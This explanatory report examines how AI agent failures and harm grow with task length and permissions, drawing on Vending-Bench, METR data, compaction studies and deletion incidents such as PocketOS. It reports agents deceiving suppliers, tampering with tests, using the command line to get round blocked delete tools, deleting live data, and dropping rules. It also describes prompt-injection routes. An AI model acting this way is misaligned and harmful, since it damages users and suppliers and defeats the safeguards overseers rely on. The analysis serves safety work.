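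Zhao proved a general version of this. If a Weibull curve with a shape (k) of 0.6 fits a whole benchmark, the shape within each task could be 0.6 or anything higher, including 1 (a constant hazard rate) and 2 (a steeply rising one). Hamilton's estimates therefore give a minimum for k but no maximum. METR's logistic curve has the same problem. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard rate, and the fitted shape was 0.53. The figure of 0.37 for people may be too low for the same reason, because it also pools people of different abilities.

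METR's tasks differ this much in difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so it succeeds about half the time on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks and always failed on another third. If each run were a coin flip, all six runs would end the same way on only about 3% of the tasks.

### Comparing one long run with two short ones

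METR runs each task several times, and Zhao uses the repeats to check whether the hazard rate changes within a task. In the shop example with constant hazard rates, two separate attempts at the same one-hour job both succeed 41% of the time (the average of 81% for product pages and 1% for payment code). A single attempt at a two-hour job also succeeds 41% of the time, because with a constant hazard rate it makes no difference whether two hours of work come in one run or two. With the rising rates, the two one-hour attempts still both succeed 41% of the time, but the two-hour attempt succeeds only 38.5% of the time. If one long run succeeds less often than two runs of half the length both do, that points to a hazard rate that rises within tasks. If it succeeds more often, that points to a rate that falls.

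Zhao applied this comparison to two public releases of METR's run records, with 170 and 228 tasks. No version of the main analysis showed a significant fall in the hazard rate for any model, which doesn't rule one out. Zhao found some evidence of a rise for the leading models, those with a time horizon of at least 100 minutes. When Zhao compared runs that METR had launched in different batches, the rise was significant for all five leading models in the older release and three of five in the newer one. But among tasks that METR had timed actual people doing, the rise was significant for three of five in the older release and none of ten in the newer one.

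Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the longest tasks that an agent has at least a 50% chance of completing in each of four attempts. On average, these tasks were about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary time horizon. A constant hazard rate would make them four times shorter, so this result also points to a rising hazard rate.

The method assumes that runs of the same task are independent. If something makes them succeed or fail together, such as a fault in the testing system, both runs in a pair succeed too often and the hazard rate appears to rise. Zhao therefore compared runs from different batches.

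It also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder from the outset, an agent will do worse on one long run than on two short ones even if it never deteriorates. Zhao proved that you usually can't tell whether this has happened from results recorded only at the end of a task. There is some reason to think longer tasks are harder in this way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

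### The same steps in a longer task

To test the assumption, Zhao ran four preregistered experiments in which the same steps formed either a whole task or the first half of a longer one. The model received a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step it had to multiply the last result by the next number in one list, then add the next number from the other. In the first experiment, Alibaba's small open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 of these problems eight times at each of two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 when another 24 followed.

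That is a drop of 15.5 percentage points. The second experiment found drops of 14.0 and 12.8 points under two sampling settings, and the third found a drop of 9.5 points. In the fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps.

Most of Qwen3-8B's drop in accuracy came from the longer lists in the prompt. Its accuracy fell by 11.5 points when it still had to give only 24 answers but its lists were long enough for 48, even though the longer lists added just 144 tokens. Asking for all 48 answers lowered it by a further 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. With gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained about half of the drop, and asking for more answers explained much of the rest. Much of the added difficulty was therefore present before the model took its first step, but an analyst who had only the final results could easily mistake it for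 a decline in the agent's performance during the task.

The hazard rate rose during the runs as well. Zhao showed this by comparing the first and second halves of each long run, which doesn't require any assumption about tasks of different lengths. In the first experiment, the share of runs with all 48 steps correct was about 50 percentage points lower than if the second half had been as risky as the first. For gpt-oss-20b, over 96 steps, it was 13 points lower. Because Zhao counted only the first mistake in each run, earlier wrong answers can't explain the rise.

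When Zhao presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task, beginning from the correct value, the error rate fell back to about what it was in a short task. A developer could do something similar by splitting up a long job, but only if someone can confirm the work so far is right.

The experiments used two fairly small models on arithmetic, without tools. An agent that runs tests as it works has chances to notice its mistakes, so its hazard rate might behave quite differently. It is still unknown whether the hazard rate rises or falls during real agent work, but the case for a falling rate has mostly failed, and the remaining evidence leans toward a rising one. If k were 1.5 within tasks, doubling the length of a run would multiply the accumulated hazard by about 2.8 instead of 2. Failures would then grow faster than in proportion to run length, but they would grow smoothly, because a Weibull curve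 has no sudden jump.

### From failed tasks to harm

A time horizon depends only on how many runs succeed, so it leaves out harm. A run that passes may do more damage than one that fails, because people use the result. METR checks its runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without properly doing the task, for instance by tampering with the tests. Human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. A small online shop probably has no one checking for this, so the fake fix would go live. METR also found that agents' performance drops substantially when it scores their work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring. An agent could pass every test of the discount code and still leave a bug that charges some customers twice.

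The cost of a failure can also change during a run. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of failing in the first hour and, if it reaches the tenth hour, a 1% chance of failing then. Each hour of work is worth $50, and a failure ruins all the work so far. The expected loss is $1 in the first hour and $5 in the tenth, so the expected harm per hour rises fivefold even though the chance of failure halves.

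## Do long runs get worse gradually or break down suddenly?

METR scores runs only at the end, so its data can't show whether an agent that failed a ten-hour task had been getting worse since the second hour or made a single mistake in the ninth that ruined the run. Periodic checks can catch a gradual decline, but an agent that breaks down suddenly may show no problems at the last check before it fails.

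Average results can't show whether long runs get worse gradually or break down suddenly. Suppose 100 copies of an agent each run a shop that earns $100 a week, and every week a tenth of the copies still working breaks down and earns nothing from then on. Average weekly earnings fall smoothly from $100 to $90, $81 and about $73, even though every shop earns either $100 or nothing. The averages would be the same if every shop's earnings fell by 10% a week, so telling the two patterns apart requires looking at individual runs.

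### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged them $2 a day. The agent finds suppliers, orders by email, sets prices and tells a second agent to stock the machine. Each job is easy, but keeping them all up for as many as 2,000 messages is hard. Most runs took five to ten hours and about 25 million tokens. Each model had five runs, each scored by the agent's net worth at the end.

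The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. Only three of its five runs made money. The other two ended with $500 or less, so the three profitable runs must have averaged over $3,300. The overall average is therefore far from the average of either group. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had one successful run and four that failed within a few days without a sale.

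Most breakdowns began with the same misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent ordered the machine stocked as if the goods had arrived. The goods often came later in the day, so this failed. Waiting would have solved the problem. Instead, Sonnet declared the business closed in one run and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. OpenAI's o3-mini typed its tool calls as ordinary text, which does nothing, for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Recoveries were rare. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up at message 245, noticed more than 800 messages later that its goods had arrived, and resumed selling.

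These breakdowns were sudden and were triggered by events rather than by the length of the run. Sonnet's run with the FBI report lasted only about 18 simulated days.

Backlund and Petersson also checked whether agents broke down because they had filled their context window, the text a model can see at one time. They limited the window to the latest 30,000 tokens, plus any notes the agent looked up. Across nine models, the day the window filled and the day sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.167. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose window filled unusually late, the correlation is 0.81. Even that would not show that a full window causes breakdowns, because a model that writes less per day reaches both points later. There is better evidence against this explanation in tests where GPT-4o mini did worse with a window of 60,000 tokens than with one of 10,000. If running out of room were the main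 problem, the larger window should have helped.

The breakdowns cost much less money than a reader of the transcripts would expect. Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, a loss of $24. The rest of the gap between that run and a good one is profit the agent never made, which is poor performance rather than damage. But breakdowns can also produce harmful emails. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had kept its money and demanded over $30,000 in compensation for a $272.50 order. No real person received that demand, but an agent with permission to send email could send one like it to a real supplier.

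### Do current models still break down?

The newest edition, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and scores agents on their final bank balance. Suppliers may now cheat, deliveries may fail, and customers may demand refunds. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 (± $1,074) over five runs. Claude Opus 5 followed with $11,182 (± $2,094).

These spreads are too narrow for the split seen in 2025. If just one of GPT-6 Astra's five runs had ended at the starting $500, the standard error would be at least $3,750, and the standard deviation would be larger still. For Claude Opus 5, the standard error would be at least $2,670. So none of those runs collapsed early and never recovered. Collapse could still be common, because five runs without one are compatible with a collapse rate of up to 45% (at 95% confidence).

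The models still earn far less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article. It recalled the paper about the test, treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible setup, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its problem was excessive caution, and the article reports no collapse.

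An agent that stays coherent can still do harm. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The benchmark counts money gained this way as success, and GPT-6 Sol's average of $14,428 over six runs was the second-best result of any model. Sonnet's worst breakdown cost $24, but an agent that competently cheats its suppliers for a year could cost them far more. Harm could therefore rise even as breakdowns become rarer.

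Tests with real money have produced modest losses. A physical shop run by a Claude agent improved after a rough start, though Anthropic still sees a wide gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents devise and start real businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89, but made no sales. One business, which offered same-day funeral programs, made two sales and lost $503. Most new businesses lose money in their first three days, so we can learn little about breakdowns from these losses.

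### Errors that invite more errors

One possible cause of a breakdown is that the agent reads its own earlier mistakes and then makes more like them. Sinha and colleagues tested this with their task of looking up numbers and keeping a running total, this time with one lookup per turn. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

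Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, which could have been due to the growing text or to the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history they had written, with a set share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history had no errors, any drop since the start must come from length, and smaller models did show such a drop. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further when the researchers put more errors into a history of the same length.

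Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier turns contained no errors, but inserting errors into those turns still made them perform worse. Asking a model to check its answers helped only partly. Deleting the earlier turns reduced the effect, as one would expect if the model was copying its past behavior.

Models trained to reason before answering did not have the problem. With reasoning switched on, Alibaba's Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Training on rewards may teach a model to get the answer right instead of continuing the text in front of it, and the software also removes old reasoning from the history, so the model reasons from scratch each turn. Most agents now reason before they act,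 so the effect probably matters less than it did in early 2025, though reasoning doesn't undo a bad edit already in the shop's files.

Later results only partly support the idea that mistakes lead to more mistakes. *The Deterministic Horizon* also found more errors after a wrong step than after a right one, but the problems where a model makes one mistake may simply be harder throughout. Only experiments that insert errors can rule that out. In Zhao's arithmetic experiments, error rates rose even before the first mistake, so something besides earlier mistakes must also make models worse during a run.

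This effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, need not cause a sudden breakdown. Suppose a model errs 1% of the time after a clean history, and its error rate rises by half a percentage point for every percentage point of earlier answers that were wrong. Its error rate then settles at 2%. For runs to split into good and ruined ones, the error rate would have to jump abruptly, for example by staying at 1% until a fifth of recent answers were wrong and then rising to 50%. An unlucky cluster of mistakes would then ruin a run permanently. In the experiment, accuracy kept falling as the researchers inserted more errors, which is consistent with gradual decline.

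### Lengthening tasks step by step

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in a controlled way. For operating-system and database tasks, they inserted steps that no agent can skip, such as a permission check. For website and simulated-robot tasks, they joined several separate tasks into one. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 and collected more than 3,100 runs.

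On website, operating system and database tasks, success held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after very few added subtasks on website tasks and after more on the other two. On robot tasks, success fell steeply almost from the start.

The run-length formula predicts that the largest fall comes first. If each subtask succeeded 80% of the time, success would go from 80% to 64%, 51% and 41%. In three of the four areas, success instead stayed flat and then dropped, so something besides a constant error rate must be at work. The added subtasks may be harder, or it may be harder to handle several at once. Wang and colleagues blame bad planning and forgotten instructions. They had a model sort the failures by cause, and two human experts who sorted 40 of them agreed only moderately (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

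HORIZON comes closer than most benchmarks to showing a threshold in autonomy, but the threshold is in success, not harm. Part of the drop in success may come from all-or-nothing scoring, since an agent must complete every joined task to pass. Like METR's curves, HORIZON's don't show when in a run the agent went wrong.

### Losing a fix already made

*AutoVend* (2026) notes that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent failed. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead examined what agents did along the way in 16,758 stored runs. The runs covered seven models and three kinds of agent software, all trying to fix real bugs in public code. For each bug, the researchers compared the files and functions the agent opened and changed with those in the accepted fix.

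On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs in Python projects, the five stronger models usually failed at the editing stage. With two of the three kinds of software, 60% to 69% of their failures came after the agent had found and edited the right functions. But on PolyBench, which covers four programming languages, the figure was only 21% to 33% with the one kind of software in the paper's main comparison, and agents more often failed to find the right code.

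Kim and colleagues sorted 914 editing failures on SWE-bench. In 40% of them, the agent reached the right code but lost its progress, a failure they call coherence collapse. Usually it edited the right file at least three times and kept none of those edits. In 97 cases, it wrote something close to the right fix and later overwrote or damaged it. In five of those cases, the agent had written the accepted fix exactly, and all five passed the full set of tests when the researchers restored them.

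Coherence collapse made up 22% of editing failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 64% in the longest. Agents could be deteriorating gradually, but the collapse could also be making the runs longer, because almost all of the increase comes from repeated failed editing, which lengthens a run. Damage to a nearly correct fix was about equally common among failures of all lengths, which suggests that it comes from a single bad decision that can happen early or late.

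None of this measures damage to anything outside the test. If the agent overwrites a correct fix for the discount code, the developer loses the fix and some time. The loss would be larger if the agent replaced a fix the shop was already using.

### Rules that disappear in a summary

A long run eventually produces more text than a model can take in, or more than anyone wants to pay for. The software that runs the agent then replaces the older messages with a short summary, a step called compaction. Suppose the developer told the agent at the start never to touch the live orders. After two hours, the summary might record that the discount fix is half done and one test still fails, but leave out the rule about live orders.

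*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often this leads to a violation. Each test gives the agent a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of harmless work, and then a request that would break the rule. A program checks whether the agent's final tool call breaks it. The table gives the share of runs with a violation, out of 27 per model in each condition.

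| Model | Rule still in view | After one summary | No rule given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 59% | 37% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 30% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 4% | 63% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| All seven | 0% | 30% | 47% |

Violations depended on whether the rule survived in the summary. In 405 summarized histories from five of the models, some containing text planted to make the summary omit the rule, the models broke the rule in 0% of runs when it survived and 38% when it didn't. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen removed it from the summary by hand and in none when Chen put it back. GLM-5.1 was not especially obedient. It broke the rules on ordinary company matters in 53% of runs when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, compared with 7% when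 it wrote its own.

Violations of ordinary rules, such as limits on spending or outside email, rose the most, by 50 percentage points. Violations rose by only 6 points for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's Social Security number. A developer's rule about a particular database probably belongs with the first group, because nothing in the model's training would prevent the action the rule forbids.

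This is a jump in the strict sense, and it happens at a known point in the run. The agent is safe while the rule is in its context, but may not be one message later, even with the same model and the same request. The size of the jump depends on the software. When Chen cut the summary from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%. In a separate test, they rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of summarizing, so a run long enough to need several summaries is at greater risk. Copying the rule back in word for word after each summary reduced violations to 0% and added about 47 tokens. Rules in the system message, a block of instructions that some software never summarizes, were also safe.

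Chen deliberately used tight summaries, so the rates in everyday use may be lower. The tests also recorded the actions the agent attempted without carrying them out. A forbidden email is closer to harm than a failed test, but the damage would depend on what the email contained.

### Goals that drift

An agent can also stop following an instruction that is still in its context. Wang and colleagues describe an email agent whose owner told it at the start never to answer requests from outside the organization. After hundreds of turns of routine mail, it answered a polite outside inquiry. Chen cites a 2026 study by Gamage in which prohibitions became less effective as conversations grew longer, even without any summarizing. Chen found no such decline in GLM-5.1, but tested it with a history of only 5,900 tokens, which is short for an agent.

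An agent's goals can also change during a run. Claude 3.5 Haiku started out selling snacks but ended up trying to win a dispute with its supplier. It first gave 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually shortened the notice to one second. The change began with a single false belief and gradually worsened, so one run can include both a sudden break and a slow decline. Most of the evidence on goals comes from individual cases like this, which show that drift happens but not how often, or whether it speeds up as runs get longer.

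### Either fine or derailed?

The 2025 vending machine runs ended either well or in ruin, but newer results fit that pattern less well. Claude Fable 5.2 ran a mediocre business, many failed code fixes were nearly right, and self-conditioning produces many intermediate levels of accuracy. Current models may still split between good and ruined runs in some settings, so this should be tested in each setting rather than assumed.

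There is also no general theory that predicts which long runs will fail. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists whether such a theory is possible as an open question. Researchers may not have tried very hard to develop one. Only 10 of the 1,419 papers in the survey's initial collection were mainly about why long runs fail, how reliability changes with length, or how to oversee agents that run for a long time. That count is rough because one person sorted the papers, largely by keyword rules.

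Some narrower predictions already work. No runs had violations when the rule survived the summary, while 38% had one when it didn't, and a developer can check the summary before the agent continues. Without such a sign, developers can only learn how often runs derail by counting. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 100 derails, a developer would need about 300 runs in a row without a derailment. A run of the original *Vending-Bench* took five to ten hours, so 300 runs of that length would take 1,500 to 3,000 hours.

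## How much does each added permission raise the possible damage?

When a run goes wrong, an agent can do only as much damage as its permissions allow. The worst breakdown in the vending-machine tests cost only $24. The same confusion in an agent with access to a company's bank account could have cost far more.

Permissions mainly affect how much damage an error does, while run length mainly affects the chance of an error, because every extra step is another opportunity to make one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to delete a file named "~". That character also stands for the user's home directory on the command line, so the agent's command deleted the home directory instead. The same command would have done no harm in a sandbox with an empty home directory.

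Suppose the agent fixing the discount code has a 1 in 100,000 chance per step of issuing a mistaken delete command, which removes everything the agent can delete.

| What the agent can delete | Cost of one mistake | Expected harm in 100 steps | Expected harm in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scratch folder | $10 | $0.01 | $0.02 |
| The project folder, with a copy elsewhere | $200 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
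| The live order database, with last night's backup elsewhere | $20,000 | $20 | $40 |
| The live database and its only backup | $500,000 | $500 | $1,000 |

Doubling the length of the run doubles the expected harm in every row. Moving down a row multiplies expected harm by 20 to 100, even though the agent is no more likely to make a mistake. The costs are invented, but any business whose most valuable data is worth thousands of times more than its scratch files will have a similar table.

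The division isn't perfect, because unneeded permissions can also make errors more likely. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark, ToolPrivBench, in which models often chose a more powerful tool than the job needed, and did so more often after a temporary failure. Longer runs can also give an agent more access, since it has more time to come across a password in a file.

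A single permission can also include most of the others. An agent that may run any command on the developer's laptop can do nearly everything the developer can.

### Harms that need several permissions at once

Suppose an attacker sends the shop a message that looks like a complaint about a discount but also tells the agent to email the customer list to a certain address. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The theft works only if the agent can read the message, read the customer list and send something out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes this combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication. Willison advises against combining all three because models can't reliably distinguish their owner's instructions from instructions in a text they are reading.

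If the leak would cost the shop $50,000, the first two permissions add nothing to the possible harm from this attack and the third adds all $50,000, whatever order the developer grants them in. So no one can judge how dangerous it is to let an agent send email without knowing what else the agent can do.

People can easily give an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out without noticing that they have combined all three. Access to an inbox supplies the first two, because anyone can write to it. Willison mentions a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that supplied all three by itself. An agent can also send data out without an email tool, for example by loading an image from a web address.

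Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule with somewhat broader categories. In one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An email assistant could comply by reading only messages from trusted senders, by working without sensitive data, or by having a person check each draft. If a job needs all three properties, Meta wants a person to supervise it or some other reliable check in place. An agent can also change which of these properties it has during a session, for example by reading the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

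The third permission makes the theft possible, but an attacker still has to try it and succeed. Willison doubts that filters help much, because vendors often advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which still lets 5% through. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who sends 50 messages has a 92% chance of getting at least one through.

Averaging across agents can hide a jump of this kind. Suppose there are 20 permissions, three of which together form a dangerous set, and many companies each grant their agents some of the 20 at random. Of the agents with five permissions, 0.9% have the full set. That share rises to 10.5% with ten permissions, 40% with 15, and 100% with all 20. Average harm plotted against the number of permissions would follow a smooth, accelerating curve, even though each agent went from no risk of this theft to the full risk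 in one step.

### Counting pairs of permissions

Some harms need only two permissions, such as reading a secret and posting to a public page. A set of n permissions contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten permissions make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. If one pair in 50 were dangerous, doubling the permissions from ten to 20 would roughly quadruple the expected number of dangerous pairs, from 0.9 to 3.8. The danger would again grow smoothly and faster than linearly.

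Most pairs are harmless, however, when most of the permissions only let the agent read, because two permissions to read can't leak or delete anything. An agent with eight permissions to read and two to send has 45 pairs, and 28 of them are read-only. With 18 to read and two to send, 153 of the 190 pairs are read-only. The pairs that could leak something, which combine one permission to read with one to send, rise from 16 to 36. Each new permission to read adds two of these pairs, so their number grows linearly unless the developer adds permissions of both kinds.

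Pairs of permissions are also harmless if nothing can pass from one to the other. An agent that holds both permissions always connects them, because it can copy what it reads into whatever it writes. Permissions held by different agents need some other connection. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) presents a model in which one agent can influence another only if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. Suppose a company has 20 agents in four groups of five, and the groups share no files or messages. Only 40 of the 190 possible pairs of agents can interact, and another group of five would add ten more.

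A single new connection can undo this separation. Two isolated groups of ten agents contain 90 pairs that can interact. If one agent from each group gets permission to message the other, influence can pass through those two agents and connect all 190 pairs. Parisel treats such a channel as two-way because a reply can contain instructions. An agent with no access to sensitive data may also have authority to approve another agent's access, and a review that checks permissions one by one could easily miss this.

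In Parisel's model, the company's security team sets a threshold to decide which connections deserve attention, so the threshold isn't an estimate of where losses jump. Parisel also cautions that a possible route between two agents is not evidence that anything harmful has passed along it.

### Experiments that take permissions away

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) varied which tools an agent could see and call. An agent that only has to summarize an email doesn't need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting, but most software offers them anyway. Iyer and Babu's software makes a risky tool available only when the task requires it and a trusted check is complete, such as the user confirming the recipient. They compared this with offering every tool and with selecting tools by relevance or by what the next step required.

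With the method in place, planted instructions could no longer trigger the risky tools they targeted, and agents still completed tasks that legitimately needed those tools. Tests with seven models, including Claude Opus 4, showed the same pattern. An agent can't call a tool that the software has removed, so the first result is partly true by construction and the second is more informative. The protection failed when the attacker could forge the confirmation, so it depended entirely on that one check.

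This experiment can't show whether damage rises linearly or through thresholds, because it compares ways of selecting tools rather than adding permissions one at a time, and it counts risky calls rather than losses. A better test would give the same agent the same jobs with one, two, three and more permissions, in a copy of a real business where researchers could estimate the cost of the damage.

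Taking permissions away can also stop agents from completing legitimate tasks. Zhong and colleagues tested coding agents on 112 simple file tasks. Google's Gemini CLI, whose built-in policy blocks access outside the project folder, completed 55% of the tasks that involved outside files, while the other products completed at least 97%. If a restriction blocks that much work, many users will turn it off.

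### What 290 public reports show

Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of real-world cases in which coding agents misused their access to files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub's issue pages, where users report faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

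The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of an attack and 83 as weaknesses without a demonstrated effect. They first worked through 100 by hand to settle on definitions. An AI agent then labeled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks, 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on (15% involved system files, 14% the user's other files and 13% secrets such as passwords). Confining agents to the project folder could therefore have prevented at most 42% of these cases. Where the outcome was known, 40% of losses were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. A typical permanent loss was personal data without a backup, or work that the developer hadn't yet saved in version control, which keeps a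 history of the code.

The researchers looked for causes in all 290 reports, and many had more than one.

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did the wrong thing | 130 | Asked to delete only files it had created, it deleted all the project's code |
| The agent ignored or lost an instruction | 56 | A summary of a long session dropped the user's rule |
| The agent obeyed planted instructions | 21 | Text on a web page led it to leak secrets |
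| A safeguard failed | 147 | With the built-in delete tool blocked, the agent used an ordinary delete command |
| Fixed permissions suited the task badly | 130 | A user turned off delete protection to remove duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project |
| The user had switched on automatic approval | 80 | The agent ran without any prompts |
| The approval prompt was uninformative | 31 | The prompt named a script but not what the script would do |

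In 77 of the reports with a failed safeguard, the agent used the command line to do what its other tools did not allow. A developer who relies on the list of granted permissions can therefore badly underestimate what an agent can do.

Only 7% of the reports involved planted instructions, so attacks like those Willison describes are rare in this collection compared with ordinary mistakes. But they are probably underreported, because a victim may never notice that a password has leaked. In 8% of the cases where the researchers knew whether the user had noticed, the user never did, and security researchers reported the case.

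People publish dramatic losses far more often than dull ones. Damage was hard to reverse in 0.07% of the developers' objections that Tang and colleagues collected, but unrecoverable in 40% of the reports here. The two figures use different definitions and populations, but selection must explain much of the more than 500-fold gap. Neither figure measures how often a run ends in a serious loss. The 290 reports come from products with millions of users, and nobody has counted the runs that went well.

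### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. A login credential didn't match, and the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held the live database at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.

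According to founder Crane's statement, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent deleted the data in nine seconds with one request, and Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation. The damage depended much less on the length of the run than on a token, a kind of password for programs, that the agent had found in a file unrelated to its task.

Crane and Railway describe the token differently. Crane writes that PocketOS had created it only to add and remove web domains, that nothing warned the company it could also delete live data, and that Railway offered no way to restrict it. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the token as the broadest type available, with access to the whole account. Narrower types existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't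 make it obvious which to choose. Railway's chief executive also said the token had full permissions, according to Leib's (2026) ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

Both sides agree that a token created for web domains could delete the live database. The project and environment limits might not have prevented this, because they restrict where a token works, and a token for the live service might well still have deleted that service's data. Crane wanted tokens restricted by operation, so that a token for managing domains could do nothing else.

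The error did much more damage because the agent's deletion could not be undone. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the agent used an older route that deleted the volume immediately. The volume's backups were stored inside it, so they were deleted too. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and on Saturday people arrived to collect cars from its customers, who had no record of the bookings.

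The loss was temporary because Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Leib reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Crane's statement predates the recovery, so retellings based only on that statement exaggerate the loss. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs.

No attacker was involved, and an agent that satisfies Meta's rule can still do this. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that reads only trusted material but can change live systems. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive permissions.

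### A television season and a failed backup

Human error caused the deletion of the edited second season of a Swedish reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, and no AI was involved, according to an investigation by its broadcaster, TV4, reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). In October 2026, a story had spread that an AI agent deleted the season. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026), published a few days before Priestley's article, traced the story to unnamed sources in the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, who said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server.

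The season was lost because a backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors can re-edit the season, but the premiere has moved from November 22 to 2027. The case isn't evidence about agents, but it shows that delete access combined with a bad backup is just as damaging when a person makes the mistake. It also shows that a count of AI incidents based on early headlines could easily be wrong.

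Another widely shared case has even weaker evidence. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. Its only named source is a Reddit post that the developer has since deleted.

### How undo changes the curve

If the shop can restore last night's database, a mistaken deletion means losing a day's orders and doing some repair work, however many years of records the database holds. Giving the agent access to more data then adds little to the worst case, as long as the agent can't also delete the backup.

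| What the agent can delete | Worst loss |
|---|---|
| Neither the database nor its backup | $0 |
| Only the backup | $50, to make a new one |
| Only the live database | $20,000 |
| Both | $500,000 |

The shop loses at most $20,050 if the mistakes made with the two permissions happen separately and it repairs each one in time. Together, the permissions allow a loss 25 times as large. The lethal trifecta involves the same kind of jump, but here an accident is enough to cause it. At PocketOS, one request deleted both the database and the backups stored with it. Programmers who rely on Git, the standard version control system, have a similar problem because Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, where an agent can delete it.

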